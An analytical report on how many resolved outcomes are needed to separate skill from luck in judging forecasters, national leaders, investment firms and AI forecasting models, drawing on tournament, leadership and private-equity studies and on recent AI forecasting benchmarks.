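Most of these measures are therefore poor substitutes for even a short record of forecasts. They would be worth more where each outcome is noisier. With k at 100, an intelligence test would be worth about 11 decisions if it were equally informative about strategic skill, but nobody has shown that it is.

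*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test meant to replace months of forecasting on about 100 questions. Test scores explained 75 percent of the variance in accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of intelligence. The top 20 percent of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.

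The test also includes real forecasting questions, and the client has to wait for those to resolve. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, says that people answer these questions by giving five values in increasing order, which together describe the range of outcomes they expect. In an earlier version of the test, the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40 percent of the variance. If k is 18, explaining 40 percent is as informative as about 12 resolved questions, and explaining 75 percent is as informative as about 54.

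A single cutoff on the test would also miss some very good forecasters, since a third of the superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile. Merkle and colleagues try to make testing more efficient by using an item response model to choose tests for each person. A test that identifies very weak forecasters is of little use for comparing two strong ones. On an independent dataset, scores from the selected tests were highly related to forecasting proficiency.

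### Does skill transfer to other topics?

There is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years, and found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". But stable accuracy across a mixed set of geopolitical questions doesn't establish that someone who forecasts elections well will also forecast mergers well.

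How stable skill appears also depends on how researchers measure it. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' rankings on the Good Judgment Project's leaderboards correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next, compared with 0.74 between random halves of the same person's questions. In its prediction markets, where participants traded on outcomes, the figures were 0.25 and 0.18. Random halves contain questions from the same periods, so temporary differences in effort or circumstances can make skill look more stable than it is.

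The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In their review, Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.39 between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty. The correlation was 0.31 for discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The correlations between short-term and long-term forecasts were 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination.

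If those were the true correlations between skills, unlimited forecasts outside an expert's specialty would be worth only 11 to 18 decisions inside it, with k at 100. But noise in the scores makes the measured correlations too low. If luck accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each calibration score, a correlation of 0.39 between scores implies 0.56 between skills, which raises the limit to about 45 decisions. However, calibration may carry over between topics mainly because overconfident people are overconfident about everything. A client who wants to know whether an advisor understands a new subject should therefore give more weight to the discrimination figures.

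*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions about threats to humanity that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters did about as well as the experts, and both groups did substantially better than educated members of the public. This suggests that much of the superforecasters' skill carried over to technical subjects. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, and such shared errors mean the questions provide fewer than 38 independent outcomes. Similar group averages also don't show how well a person's accuracy in geopolitics predicts their accuracy on climate technology.

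The value of specialist knowledge is disputed. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, physicians who worked on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than independent observers, and famous political experts tended to be more overconfident. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* concludes that it is unclear whether general forecasters outperform experts in well-defined fields, and that expertise probably matters more in complex ones such as machine learning. AI Impacts' *Forecasting methodology* lists past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with good forecasts in the Good Judgment Project.

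Skill may also extend beyond forecasting. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that accurate forecasters tend to do well on other quantitative and logical problems. *How generalizable is good judgment* cites a study of experienced golfers whose putting accuracy correlated strongly with a combined measure of consistency and discrimination. Those tasks have clear standards of success, which strategic decisions often lack.

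### Rare strategic choices

None of these studies measured how well skill at frequent small decisions correlates with skill at rare strategic ones, which is what a board needs to know. The questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition stayed open for two to three months on average and had written rules for deciding the outcome. Forecasters didn't have to think of the options, persuade anyone to act, or influence events. A strategic advisor has to do all three, often for results that arrive years later. Himmelstein and colleagues call it an open question how well their findings would carry over to other domains. They suspect that past performance might predict even better where forecasters have more expertise, but they didn't test this.

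The missing study would also be hard to run. Researchers would need a few hundred advisors who had each made many small decisions and several large ones, and an agreed way to grade the outcomes. Tournaments can recruit that many people for short questions, but few organisations have more than a handful of advisors on mergers or wars.

A board can still choose small decisions that resemble the large ones. Before a merger, it could ask each advisor to forecast how many customers will leave, when regulators will decide and how much it will cost to combine the two computer systems. Those forecasts test knowledge that the recommendation depends on, so skill at them should correlate more strongly with skill at the decision. If that correlation, r, rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the ceiling would rise from 33 decisions to 178. But the board could hardly check the correlation from its own records, because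 with ten advisors even an observed value of 0.8 has a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

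## What the records of real leaders and investors show

A board with ten advisors can't learn much from its own files about how widely skill varies. Researchers have studied far larger collections of records, covering national leaders since the 19th century, hundreds of companies and almost 2,000 private investment funds. They found clear differences within some of these groups, but rarely enough evidence to say which leaders or firms were good.

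### Reshuffling the leaders

In large US cities, average employment growth under each mayor accounts for 61 percent of the variation in growth across cities and years. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the mayors' terms into random orders and found that the averages still accounted for 61 percent, so this figure is not evidence that mayors matter. The averages can fit this well even if mayors have no effect, because some cities grow faster than others under every mayor, good years tend to come in runs, and with so many averages some of the fit is coincidence.

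Their test works as follows. The researcher

1. calculates an average outcome for each leader and records r², the share of the variation that these averages explain;
2. shuffles the order of the leaders within each country, city or firm, keeping each term in one piece and at its real length;
3. calculates r² again for the shuffled order;
4. repeats the shuffle many times, and takes as the p-value the share of shuffles that fit better than the real order.

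If leaders make a difference, results should change when the leader does, so the real order of leaders should fit the results better than nearly all the shuffled orders. The shuffling keeps each term in one piece, so runs of good years help the shuffled leaders as much as the real ones. A standard test of whether averages differ doesn't account for these runs, and it found an effect far too often in simulations where good years came in runs but leaders had no effect.

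The test works only if leaders' terms differ in length. If a country had only two leaders and each served four years, swapping them would produce the same two blocks of years and the same fit.

| Leaders | Outcome | r², real order | Average r², shuffled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| National leaders, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 |
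| National leaders, lasting democracies | Economic growth | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 |
| US mayors | Employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.429 |
| US chief executives | Return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.411 |
| Professional American football coaches | Games won | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.015 |
| Professional basketball coaches | Games won | 0.415 | 0.315 | below 0.001 |

The evidence that national leaders affect outcomes is strong overall, and it comes from autocracies and from countries that switched between autocracy and democracy. US governors seem to affect state revenue and property crime, but the test showed no effect on income or employment. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes. Coaches affected the number of games won in all six sports settings, including baseball, ice hockey and two college sports.

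Berry and Fowler tested whether chief executives affected nine outcomes at nearly 600 large US companies. They found a significant effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held (p = 0.03). With nine independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 37 percent, so this is weak evidence. Earlier studies had reported large effects, but their methods didn't account for runs of good years or for trends within each company.

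A null result doesn't mean anyone could do the job. If companies hire carefully, their chief executives may all be about equally good. The test would then find no difference between them, even if a randomly chosen replacement would do much worse. The same may be true of leaders in democracies. The test also tends to miss small effects.

Another possible problem is that employers often dismiss leaders after bad results, which can make results line up with leaders' terms even if leaders have no effect. In professional American football, the base chance that a team replaces its coach is 24 percent, and a season one standard deviation better than average lowers that chance by 13 percentage points. When Berry and Fowler simulated dismissals at the rates they observed, the false positive rate stayed between 3 and 8.5 percent, so such dismissals are unlikely to explain the strongest results.

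The size of the effect is less certain. Berry and Fowler estimate that national leaders explain about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. These estimates are inconsistent. Growth within countries has a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so if leaders explained 24 percent of the variance, the standard deviation of their effects would be √0.24 × 6.0, or about 2.9 points. A standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to only about 6 percent of the variance.

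The smaller effect agrees with an earlier study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, described in Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2007). They looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. Across 57 of these deaths, growth changed by more than chance would explain, which implied that leaders' effects have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The disruption of a sudden death may have caused part of the change, but the shuffling test avoids that problem and still found an effect.

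### What the test can't say about one coach

A p-value of 0.003 for national leaders is good evidence that some are better for growth than others, but it doesn't show which ones. Berry and Fowler stress this limit and use American football coaches to illustrate how hard it is to judge one person.

They simulated 10,000 histories of the professional league in which coaches had no effect, with realistic runs of good seasons and realistic dismissals. They compared each real record with the best one in each simulated history, because people ask about a coach only after noticing an impressive record. After adjusting for opponents and home advantage, Adam Walsh had the best first season, in 1945. At least one simulated coach did as well in 62 percent of the histories. George Seifert had the best first two seasons, and at least one simulated coach did better in 57 percent of the histories.

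No coach's record was statistically significant after four seasons. After five, the best was Paul Brown's, with a p-value of 0.008. Only five of the 10,000 simulated histories matched Bill Belichick's record over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, so luck is a very poor explanation for it.

Five seasons contain more than 50 games, each with a clear result the same day. Few strategic advisors will ever have a record like that. Yet five seasons were enough to tell skill from luck only for the coach with the most successful first five seasons in the league's history, and not for the coaches just behind him.

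### Why growth in office is a poor guide

*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) shows that giving every national leader the same rating is usually more accurate than rating each one by average growth during their time in office.

They first subtract the average for the leader's region in each year, which removes global booms and regional slumps. They then treat what remains as a sum of three parts:

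growth = leader's effect + country's effect + noise

The country's effect covers lasting influences such as institutions and geography. In the simulations, the leaders' effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the countries' effects 1 point, and the noise in a single year 5 points. For a leader who serves six years, which is about the average tenure, the noise in average growth has a variance of 25/6, or about 4.2. The country's effect adds 1 and the leader's effect adds 2.25, so the leader's effect accounts for only 30 percent of the total variance. For a leader who serves one year, it accounts for 8 percent.

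Easterly and Pennings simulated leaders using real terms of office but drew the three parts at random, so they knew each leader's true effect. Estimating that effect from average growth gave a root mean squared error of 3.22 points, compared with 1.50 points for assuming that every leader had an effect of zero. When one leader's average growth was a point higher than another's, the true effect was only 0.18 points higher on average.

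Their own method borrows from research on how much teachers raise pupils' test scores. It adjusts for the country and then shrinks the result:

estimate = ψ × (growth under the leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

The factor γ averages 0.57. It is below 1 because growth under other leaders also reflects those leaders' luck and effects, which makes it an imperfect measure of the country's effect. The weight ψ averages 0.28. This method missed the true effect by 1.28 points, the smallest error of the three methods but only modestly better than assuming an effect of zero.

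Take a leader whose country grew 3 points faster than its region for six years, and 1 point faster under other leaders. With γ at 0.57, the weight ψ is 0.33 and the estimate is

0.33 × (3 − 0.57 × 1) ≈ 0.8 points a year

The 95 percent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.2 points, so even the direction of the leader's effect is uncertain. For the interval to exclude zero, adjusted growth would have to be 7.3 points a year above the regional average for all six years.

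In the real data, about 45 of 650 leaders had effects that were statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample included only leaders with at least three years in office and complete growth figures. If the model is right, luck alone probably doesn't explain most of the 45 results. In the example above, a leader with no effect would be 7.3 points above or below the average less than once in 1,000 terms. For the other 93 percent of leaders, the growth figures can't show whether the leader helped or harmed the economy.

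A longer term reduces the noise but makes it harder to separate the leader's effect on growth from the country's. Paul Biya of Cameroon and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe each held power for about two-thirds of the years in their countries' data, which leaves few years under other leaders for comparison. Autocrats' effects vary more than democratic leaders' do, but growth in autocracies is also noisier, so autocrats are no more likely to stand out.

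Among the leaders who stand out, Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, has the largest positive effect, and many people would expect him on such a list. General Raoul Cédras of Haiti, who has the most negative effect, is a more surprising name because he is largely forgotten. He overthrew an elected president, and foreign sanctions then crippled the economy. Growth figures can't separate the effect of the coup from that of the sanctions, and the model doesn't account separately for finance ministers, central bankers or foreign governments.

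The list of leaders who stand out often changes when Easterly and Pennings use other sources of growth data, so the individual names are less certain than the general result. The published version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), uses intervals that depend less on the assumed distribution of leaders' effects. It still finds that relatively few leaders stand out and that average growth is mostly useless for measuring a leader's contribution.

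### Private equity funds that overlap

Investment firms have a clearer goal than governments, and their results are easier to compare. A private equity firm raises a fund from investors, then buys and sells stakes in companies over about ten years. Venture capital funds back young companies, while buyout funds take over established ones. Firms often raise a new fund before the previous one has finished, and when two funds from the same firm overlap, they do so for about six years on average.

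Earlier research found that a firm's return on one fund helps to predict its return on the next. This pattern can arise without skill, because two funds that own similar companies during the same boom will both do well. Korteweg and Sørensen call this spurious persistence. They removed its effect from their analysis of 1,924 completed funds that 831 firms raised between 1969 and 2001.

Their model divides a fund's ten-year return into a lasting effect of the firm, yearly shocks shared by all the firm's active funds, and luck specific to the fund. If two funds from one firm overlap for N years, the covariance between their returns is

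lasting differences between firms + N × variance of one year's shared shock

The first term doesn't depend on the overlap and the second grows with it. By comparing pairs of funds with short and long overlaps, the model can estimate both. In one version for venture capital, the lasting differences contribute 0.243 and each shared year adds 0.0675. Two funds with 5.8 shared years therefore have a covariance of

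0.243 + 5.8 × 0.0675 ≈ 0.635

and 62 percent of it comes from the overlap. Across all fund types and versions of the model, the average is 44 percent.

The remaining differences between firms are large. After fees, a firm at the 75th percentile has an expected annual return 7 to 8 percentage points higher than one at the 25th. This gap excludes luck, which makes the actual results of the best and worst funds differ even more.

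An investor who could identify the better firms would therefore gain a lot, but the returns are too noisy to show which firms those are. Under the model, when an investor first estimates a firm's lasting effect, a single venture capital fund's return should get a weight of only 0.035 to 0.051. This means the shrinkage constant k is about 19 to 28 funds. For buyout funds, k is about six, and for the remaining types, mostly real estate funds and funds that invest in other funds, it is four or five.

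Korteweg and Sørensen also calculate how often firms with past results in the top quarter have expected returns in the top quarter. If results were pure luck, the share would be 25 percent. After five funds, it is 37 percent for venture capital, 47 percent for buyouts and 51 percent for the other types. After 50 funds, it is 53 percent for venture capital and no more than 61 percent for any type.

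These chances may be somewhat too low. If returns follow a normal distribution, the variances in the paper imply chances of about 43 percent for venture capital after five funds and 68 percent after 50. The full model allows for venture capital's skewed returns, but averaging 50 funds should remove most of the effect of the skew. Under either set of figures, an investor who judges by five past funds that a venture firm is in the top quarter is more likely to be wrong than right.

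Buyouts Insider's *Are GPs skillful, or just lucky?* reported, from an earlier draft of the paper, that investors would need 25 to 50 past funds to identify a top venture capital firm with reasonable certainty. The accepted version gives the number as "25 or more". That is close to the k of 19 to 28, the number of funds at which a firm's record counts as much as the average for all firms. "Reasonable certainty" is an overstatement, since the paper's own figure for 50 funds is 53 percent.

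No firm in the data had managed close to 50 funds. The median venture capital firm had completed one, and about 95 percent had completed five or fewer. A firm that started a fund every two years would need about 50 years to start 25, and because those funds would overlap, they would provide less evidence than 25 separate ones. Korteweg and Sørensen think this explains why investors increasingly study a firm's individual deals, partners and internal organisation instead of relying on its past returns.

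Investors can tell skilled firms from lucky ones faster in some parts of the market. Among venture capital firms with smaller funds, the gap between the top and bottom quarters is about 12 points a year, compared with 6.5 for those with larger funds, and each return carries more information about the firm. But lasting differences between firms shrank over the period, particularly in venture capital, so an investor who combines data from old and new funds may overestimate how much firms differ now.

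### How long careers last

The length of a career limits how many strategic decisions a person can have on record. Berry and Fowler report the yearly turnover rate for each kind of leader, and dividing 1 by that rate gives a rough average of the years spent in one post.

| Role | Replaced each year | Average time in post |
|---|---|---|
| Professional ice hockey coach | 36% | 2.7 years |
| National leader in a lasting democracy | 27% | 3.7 years |
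| Professional American football coach | 24% | 4.1 years |
| US governor | 20% | 5.0 years |
| Mayor of a large US city | 16% | 6.1 years |
| Chief executive of a large US company | 11% | 8.8 years |
| National leader in a lasting autocracy | 5.5% | 18 years |

Even the best football coaching record became statistically significant only in the fifth season, and the average coach leaves before then. If major decisions take five years to resolve, the average democratic leader will leave office before the first result is known. People who hold several posts, and advisors who outlast the leaders they serve, may build longer records, but their decisions in different posts may be harder to compare.

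Time in office doesn't show how many major decisions a leader made. A general may fight many small battles and one that decides the war, and a president may face several crises in one year and none in the next. The calculation below assumes three major decisions every year, which is probably too high for decisions as big as a merger or a war.

### One advisor's career

Consider an advisor who makes three major decisions a year for eight years, close to the average time a chief executive serves. Each decision takes five years to resolve. Of the 24 decisions, only the nine from the first three years have known outcomes when the advisor leaves. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, their effective sample size is

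9 / (1 + 8 × 0.2) ≈ 3.5

An advisor who is right 70 percent of the time needs 37 independent outcomes for the usual test. No advisor can pass a 5 percent test against a coin flip with fewer than five outcomes, because a guesser gets four out of four right 6.25 percent of the time.

Suppose seven of the nine decisions turned out well. If advisors' success rates average 55 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, shrinking this advisor's 78 percent record toward that average gives an estimate of 55.8 percent. After eight years, the client knows little more about this advisor than about advisors in general.

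The next table changes the assumptions about time and the number of decisions, first at a correlation of 0.2 and then at 0.02.

| Change to the career | Outcomes known | Worth at 0.2 | Worth at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Decisions resolve in one year | 21 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| Client waits five more years for every outcome | 24 | 4.3 | 16.4 |
| Ten decisions a year | 30 | 4.4 | 19.0 |
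| Career lasts 16 years | 33 | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Ten decisions a year for 16 years, each resolved in one year | 150 | 4.9 | 37.7 |

At a correlation of 0.2, none of these changes comes close to the equivalent of 37 independent outcomes, because the limit is 5. A record can be long enough only if the correlation is below 1/37, or about 0.027. Even at 0.02, it takes 140 known outcomes.

Removing the correlation alone isn't enough either. With nine independent outcomes, the test requires at least eight correct, and an advisor who is right 70 percent of the time would pass only 20 percent of the time. With independent outcomes and a five-year wait for each, the advisor would need a career of about 18 years at three decisions a year, or eight years at 13 decisions a year.

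A more skilled advisor needs fewer outcomes to pass the test. An advisor who is right 90 percent of the time would have a 77 percent chance of passing with nine independent outcomes. For one who is right 80 percent of the time, 18 are enough, so the 21 outcomes known when decisions resolve in one year would suffice. One who is right 60 percent of the time would need 153, which would take 56 years at three decisions a year and a five-year wait for results.

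These calculations assume that every pair of decisions is equally correlated. If decisions made in the same year have a correlation of 0.2 but decisions made in different years are unrelated, each year's three decisions are worth 2.1 independent outcomes. The basic career then provides 6.4, and reaching 37 takes about 23 years, including the wait for the last results. The number of independent outcomes is no longer limited to 5, but 23 years is longer than the average time in any post in the table.

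The client has more control over what the advisor records. Suppose each decision comes with four forecasts that resolve within a year, such as whether a regulator will approve a merger or a rival will cut its prices. If forecasts about the same decision have a correlation of 0.2 and those about different decisions are independent, each set of four gives as much information as 2.5 independent outcomes. By the end of the eight years, 21 decisions will have resolved forecasts, equivalent to about 52 independent outcomes in total. That is enough to detect someone who is right on 70 percent of such forecasts, but forecasting skill is evidence of good strategic advice only to the extent that the two are related.

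## Scoring AI advisors

A human advisor may leave office with only nine known outcomes, while an AI model can forecast more events than that in a minute. Several models can answer the same questions, and the client can log every answer and the evidence behind it. This makes it much easier to build a long record of forecasts that resolve within months. It helps little with decisions whose results take years, and each question still has only one outcome.

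### A record of 1,499 questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions on subjects such as drug approvals, court cases and hurricanes. In October 2025 other agents searched the web for evidence on each question, and the researchers stored the results. Models then used the stored evidence to estimate probabilities. A model released weeks later could answer the same questions without reading newer reports.

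Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134 (95 percent interval 0.123 to 0.146), and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 (0.141 to 0.157). The intervals overlap, but when the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. Both models had answered the same questions from the same evidence, which removed much of the luck from the comparison.

AI agents also graded the outcomes, and a human expert who checked 100 of them found four errors. If graders reversed 5 percent of outcomes at random, an advisor's edge over a coin flip would look a tenth smaller, and the client would need about 23 percent more questions to detect it. Correlation between outcomes is a bigger concern than grading errors, because a single event could decide many questions. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 were about Gaza diplomacy and 61 were about Iran's nuclear programme.

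Such forecasts are also cheap. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a forecast from human superforecasters may take a week and cost over $10,000. FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

### Many runs, one outcome

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a client can average out this variation by running it many times. Suppose the client runs a model m times on each of n independent cases. Let R be the variance in score between runs on the same case, and let C be the variance between cases that would remain after unlimited runs. C includes the luck in the outcomes. The variance of the model's average score is

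C/n + R/(nm)

More runs per case shrink only the second term. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with C at 0.20 and R at 0.04. One run on each of 150 cases gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. A hundred runs on each case give 15,000 answers but reduce the standard error only to 3.7 points. One run on each of 15,000 separate cases would give the same number of answers and a standard error of 0.4 points.

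For *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models 100 questions with 38 different prompts and collected 14,781 forecasts. They had only 100 outcomes, so they compared each prompt with a plain one on the same question and model. A prompt that told the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their average Brier score worse by 0.03, and one other prompt worsened it by a similar amount. The other prompts made no statistically significant difference.

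Repeated runs can still improve the advice. If a model's probabilities for the same case vary between runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, averaging them improves the expected Brier score by 0.01 over a single run. But a client who plans to use averaged forecasts should score the averages and count each case once.

### Beating the market price

Many AI forecasters can look up what other people expect, so a coin flip is too low a benchmark for them. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) propose scoring AI agents against prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Each agent submits a coded version of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so it can't copy its rivals or change its answers. An agent's edge on a question is the market's Brier score minus the agent's.

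If the market gives an event probability b, the agent gives it p and the true probability is q, luck contributes a variance of

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

to the edge on that question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume even bets and a typical disagreement of 15 points. With 5 percent false positives and 80 percent power, the number of forecasts needed is then 0.139 divided by the square of the edge. That is about 350 for an edge of 0.02 and 1,400 for 0.01. For the edges of 0.003 to 0.008 that they assume for leading models, it is between 2,200 and 15,500. At their suggested pace of 200 rounds a year with seven questions each, 15,500 forecasts would take 11 years.

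The paper's leaderboard lists real models, but its scores come from a simulation and don't measure anything about those models. The best three simulated agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005 after 350 forecasts, none of them statistically significant.

The largest sample sizes may be too high because they assume that the agent and the market disagree by 15 points however small the agent's edge is. An agent that knew the true probabilities and differed from the market by about seven points would have an edge of 0.005. It would need about 1,240 forecasts to show that edge, while the paper's formula gives 5,600. The figures are also too low in one respect, because they assume that questions are independent. If the edges on the seven questions in a round had a correlation of 0.2, 350 forecasts would provide only as much evidence as about 160 independent ones.

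Nechepurenko and Shuvalov advise against judging agents by trading profits, which also depend on the timing and size of bets. They cite a test in which six models lost an average of 22.6 percent on the betting site Kalshi and 1.1 percent on another, Polymarket.

### Thirty ventures and 870 comparisons

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested a task closer to strategic advice. The researchers took 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked AI models and people to predict which would raise more. The models and people all read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each of 19 models compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30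 projects on camera without technology. The researchers registered all the predictions before the fundraising ended.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper gives the best human's score as about 60 percent of pairs in its introduction and discussion, but 67 percent in its results section. The 67 percent figure fits the correlation of 0.45 better.

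The tournament's 870 comparisons involve only 30 outcomes. The usual approximation for correlations gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.52 to 0.87 for the best model and 0.11 to 0.70 for the best investor. In the researchers' own test, the difference between the two had a p-value of 0.063. The model's lead over the managers was much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001.

The best of 19 models also had more chances to be lucky than the best of three investors. Csaszar and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the models, but no people, on 26 new projects. The leading models did slightly worse but stayed among the best, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that some models have skill at this task, but three investors are too few to show how those models compare with good investors in general.

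The results look different when measured by money raised. The managers' five favourite projects raised 85 percent as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's five raised only 50 percent as much. But the most successful project raised $481,926, about 41 percent of the top five's total, so a forecaster's result on this measure depends heavily on whether their five included that project.

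### AI against skilled human forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It takes some questions from prediction markets, generates others automatically from databases, and adjusts scores for difficulty, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

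In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the top system, Cassi AI's, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Three months earlier, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 out of 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

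Any two forecasters are indistinguishable over a short enough record, so failing to find a difference between them doesn't prove they are equally good. To show that two forecasters are within 0.01 Brier points of each other, a client would need about 1,900 questions that both have answered, if their forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on even bets. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

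Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same objection in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. One respondent in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compares ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they received with the questions. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 442 had scored worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of the others without any skill of its own.

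Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its paid Pro forecasters and the best bots answer the same questions. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and johnbash) gives the bot team's score against the Pros for four quarters. The score is based on the difference in log scores, multiplied by 100, and is negative when the Pros did better.

| Quarter | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
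| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. The intervals are so wide that a smaller gap could go undetected. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80 percent power would take about six times as many questions as a typical quarter provided.

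The Pros also won the most recent comparison. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions and finished ahead of the top ten bots. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot was also leading a bots-only Metaculus contest, but that contest runs over about the same months as the Cup, so the same events may have helped it in both.

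Winning a tournament this large is weak evidence that Liang's bot is the best forecaster. The bots' three places in the top five are better evidence that AI systems as a group are good, but if the bots share errors, one lucky error could lift several at once. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than stringent head-to-head tests. The results of the Cup and the Pro comparison are compatible if AI systems have caught up with most strong amateurs but not yet with a selected team of professionals.

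Betting profits are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, although the firm's bot missed the top five in the Cup. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake that much. If a million people without skill had tried, an average of up to 18 would have succeeded. Most bettors don't take such risks, so luck isn't the obvious explanation, but people heard about this record only because it was exceptional.

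### Answers that leaked into the training data

Asking a model about events that have already happened quickly produces a long record, but the answers may have been in its training data. If the model learned the answers to 20 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions this way and does no better than chance on the rest, it will be right about 60 percent of the time. Adding more questions of the same kind will only make this false sign of skill look more significant.

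Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models about 568 resolved Metaculus questions and flagged a question as probably leaked if all three were right and nearly certain. The rule flagged 27.1 percent of the questions, but it also catches questions that were simply easy. The Metaculus community, which made its forecasts before the events, had a Brier score of 0.084 on all the questions and 0.100 without the flagged ones, so it had found the flagged questions easier too.

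Web searches can leak answers as well. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, discusses an AI system that scored 0.108 on two resolved rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of its search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 1.65 percent of the questions, they would account for more than half of the system's lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 open markets, but acknowledged that 64 was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

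The only complete protection is to use questions that nobody can answer yet, which brings back the wait for outcomes.

### Errors that models share

A client who consults three AI models may not be getting three independent opinions. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concluded that the three were effectively a single source with some noise.

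The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. When two forecasters predict the same event, the randomness of its outcome affects both errors, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasters' mistakes are unrelated. For events with a 50% chance, if each forecast is typically off by ten percentage points in a random direction, the correlation will be 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. To measure shared mistakes, a researcher would have to compare each forecast with a good estimate of the true probability.

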